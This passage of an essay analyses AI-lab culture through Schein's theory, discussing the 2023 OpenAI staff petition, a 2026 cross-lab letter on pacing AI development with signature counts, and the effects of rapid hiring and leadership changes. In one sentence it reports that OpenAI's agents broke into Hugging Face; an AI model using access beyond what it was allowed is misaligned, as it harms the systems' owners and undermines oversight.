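The petition is much weaker evidence that 97% of the staff shared Altman's values. Employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Shontell (2023) wrote in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* that the deal was "as good as dead" without him. She also understood that a venture capital firm had helped to draft the petition. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* relays comments from a former employee, who called the threat to join Microsoft "sort of a bluff", and from someone who wanted to protect the shares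 but thought Altman was "not the best CEO".

Even people with strong complaints about Altman backed him. Sutskever testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, thought Altman was creating chaos among the executives but wanted him to stay because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Once most of their colleagues had signed, some employees may also have found it awkward to refuse.

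Altman had still created much of what the staff were protecting, including the company and the value of their shares. The crisis also affected who stayed. Transformer reported that Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo, Leopold Aschenbrenner and the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe all appeared not to have signed the staff letter, though Leike had called on the board to resign. All four had left by mid-May 2024, and only Aschenbrenner was dismissed, so the company lost several doubters without Altman having to remove most of them.

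### Pacing the Frontier

Staff of competing labs acted together in July 2026, days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they asked the US government to back international work on technical and regulatory methods that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted a way to slow down if necessary, not an immediate slowdown, although Gold's (2026) headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, implied otherwise. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement.

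The figures in the table come from a count reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The count compares the number of signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn on 28 July.

| Lab | Signatures | Share of staff | Some senior signatories | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% | Dario Amodei and four other co-founders | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% | Jakub Pachocki, Mark Chen | Endorsed it |
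| Google, including Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% | Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind | Did not immediately reply to CNN |
| Meta | Not counted | Not counted | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI | Declined to comment |

LinkedIn overstates staff numbers, especially OpenAI's. It listed 10,473 OpenAI employees when the company was planning to have about 8,000 by the end of the year. A total of 8,000 would put OpenAI's share at 4.4%, still less than half of Anthropic's.

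The letter supports Schein's idea that some assumptions belong to an occupation. Researchers at competing companies signed the same text about their industry, and many of them had more in common with one another than with their own sales departments. The signatories also said that competition is why no company slows down. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

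But the differences between labs match their leaders' positions. Amodei signed, and his employees were far more likely to sign than those at other labs. Thezvi found xAI conspicuously missing from the list. Leaders may have made signing feel safe, or hired people who already agreed with them. Thezvi also thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, so the letter was hardly a revolt against management. The signatories didn't all mean the same thing by signing, either. In The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer, a Google employee, calls deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but says he signed because he would prefer a plan to a panicked response.

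In 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and the board gave in within days. In 2026 fewer than one in ten employees at any lab signed a request to the government that demanded nothing of their employers. Employees have shown that they can save their company and its leader, but not that they can make it slow down. A better test would be a few hundred researchers refusing to work on a particular training run, which hasn't happened at any lab.

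### When most of the staff are new

OpenAI had 770 employees during the board crisis and about 4,500 in March 2026, so at most 17% of the staff that spring had lived through it, and the rest knew it only through stories. If the company reaches 8,000 employees, the share who lived through it will be below 10%.

In March, OpenAI was planning to hire an average of a dozen people a day. At that rate, a manager with six months' experience may be explaining the company to someone in their first week. Schein noted that each level of management restates decisions in its own language for the level below, and sometimes distorts them. Growth adds levels, so most employees hear a message from Altman after several people have retold it.

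Some of those people don't stay long. Denise Dresser became OpenAI's first chief revenue officer in December 2025 and left about eight months later, in the same week that former chief operating officer Brad Lightcap announced his departure, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI被曝ARR破2000亿，官宣首席营收官再换帅* (2026). The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* reports that Brockman phoned her to say her time there was ending. A salesperson who joined in the spring had a new boss by the autumn, whereas Schein's mechanisms depend on leaders behaving consistently over a long period.

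Hypergrowth is therefore a better explanation than Schein's account of founders for why one lab can contain several cultures, as Joanne Martin would expect. A safety researcher hired in 2022 and a salesperson hired last month may have almost no assumptions in common. Growth may also increase the founders' influence, because when everyone else is new or about to leave, the founders are the only people whose behaviour staff can watch for years.

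### More than one leader

Founders often disagree, too. Altman testified that Musk had "demotivated" key researchers at OpenAI by ranking their accomplishments, that this had damaged the culture, and that morale improved when Musk left the board in 2018 (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). Altman was defending himself against Musk's lawsuit, so he had a reason to exaggerate. If he is right, a leader can harm a culture quickly but may not have embedded anything in it by the time he leaves. Schein's rules cover disagreement among leaders, since he expected mixed signals to produce subcultures. But when leaders disagree, outsiders cannot treat a lab's decisions as evidence of one person's values. For example, some of OpenAI's leaders supported Balesni's work on monitorability, but the company still dismissed him.

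The leaders of the labs at Google DeepMind and Meta answer to a parent company's chief executive. Demis Hassabis reports to Sundar Pichai, who rose through Google's ranks and so fits Schein's description of a promoted executive better than his description of a founder. Pichai moved the Responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind, and Google, not the lab, made the pledge on weapons and later dropped it. Senior people at both labs signed the July letter, but neither parent company endorsed it in CNN's report. This suggests that a researcher at Google DeepMind cannot tell from Hassabis's views alone what the company will do. It does not show that Pichai or Mark Zuckerberg disagreed with the letter, since a large listed company has many reasons to avoid commenting.

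Meta is the nearest thing to an experiment, because Zuckerberg stayed while the head of his most prominent AI lab changed. Yann LeCun built a lab around open publication, and Alexandr Wang later took over a new one with a different purpose. Researchers who had joined LeCun's lab could not preserve its priorities against Zuckerberg's wishes, which suggests that Zuckerberg had more influence than the lab's leader. But Meta was also falling behind its competitors, and another owner might have made the same change.

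A clearer test would be a lab that lost its founder but still faced the same competitors. Schein predicted that a successor usually brings a company back into line with its industry. Mowshowitz thinks the Long-Term Benefit Trust will take control of Anthropic once enough of the founders have left, and he expects it to govern soundly but not to focus on AI safety.
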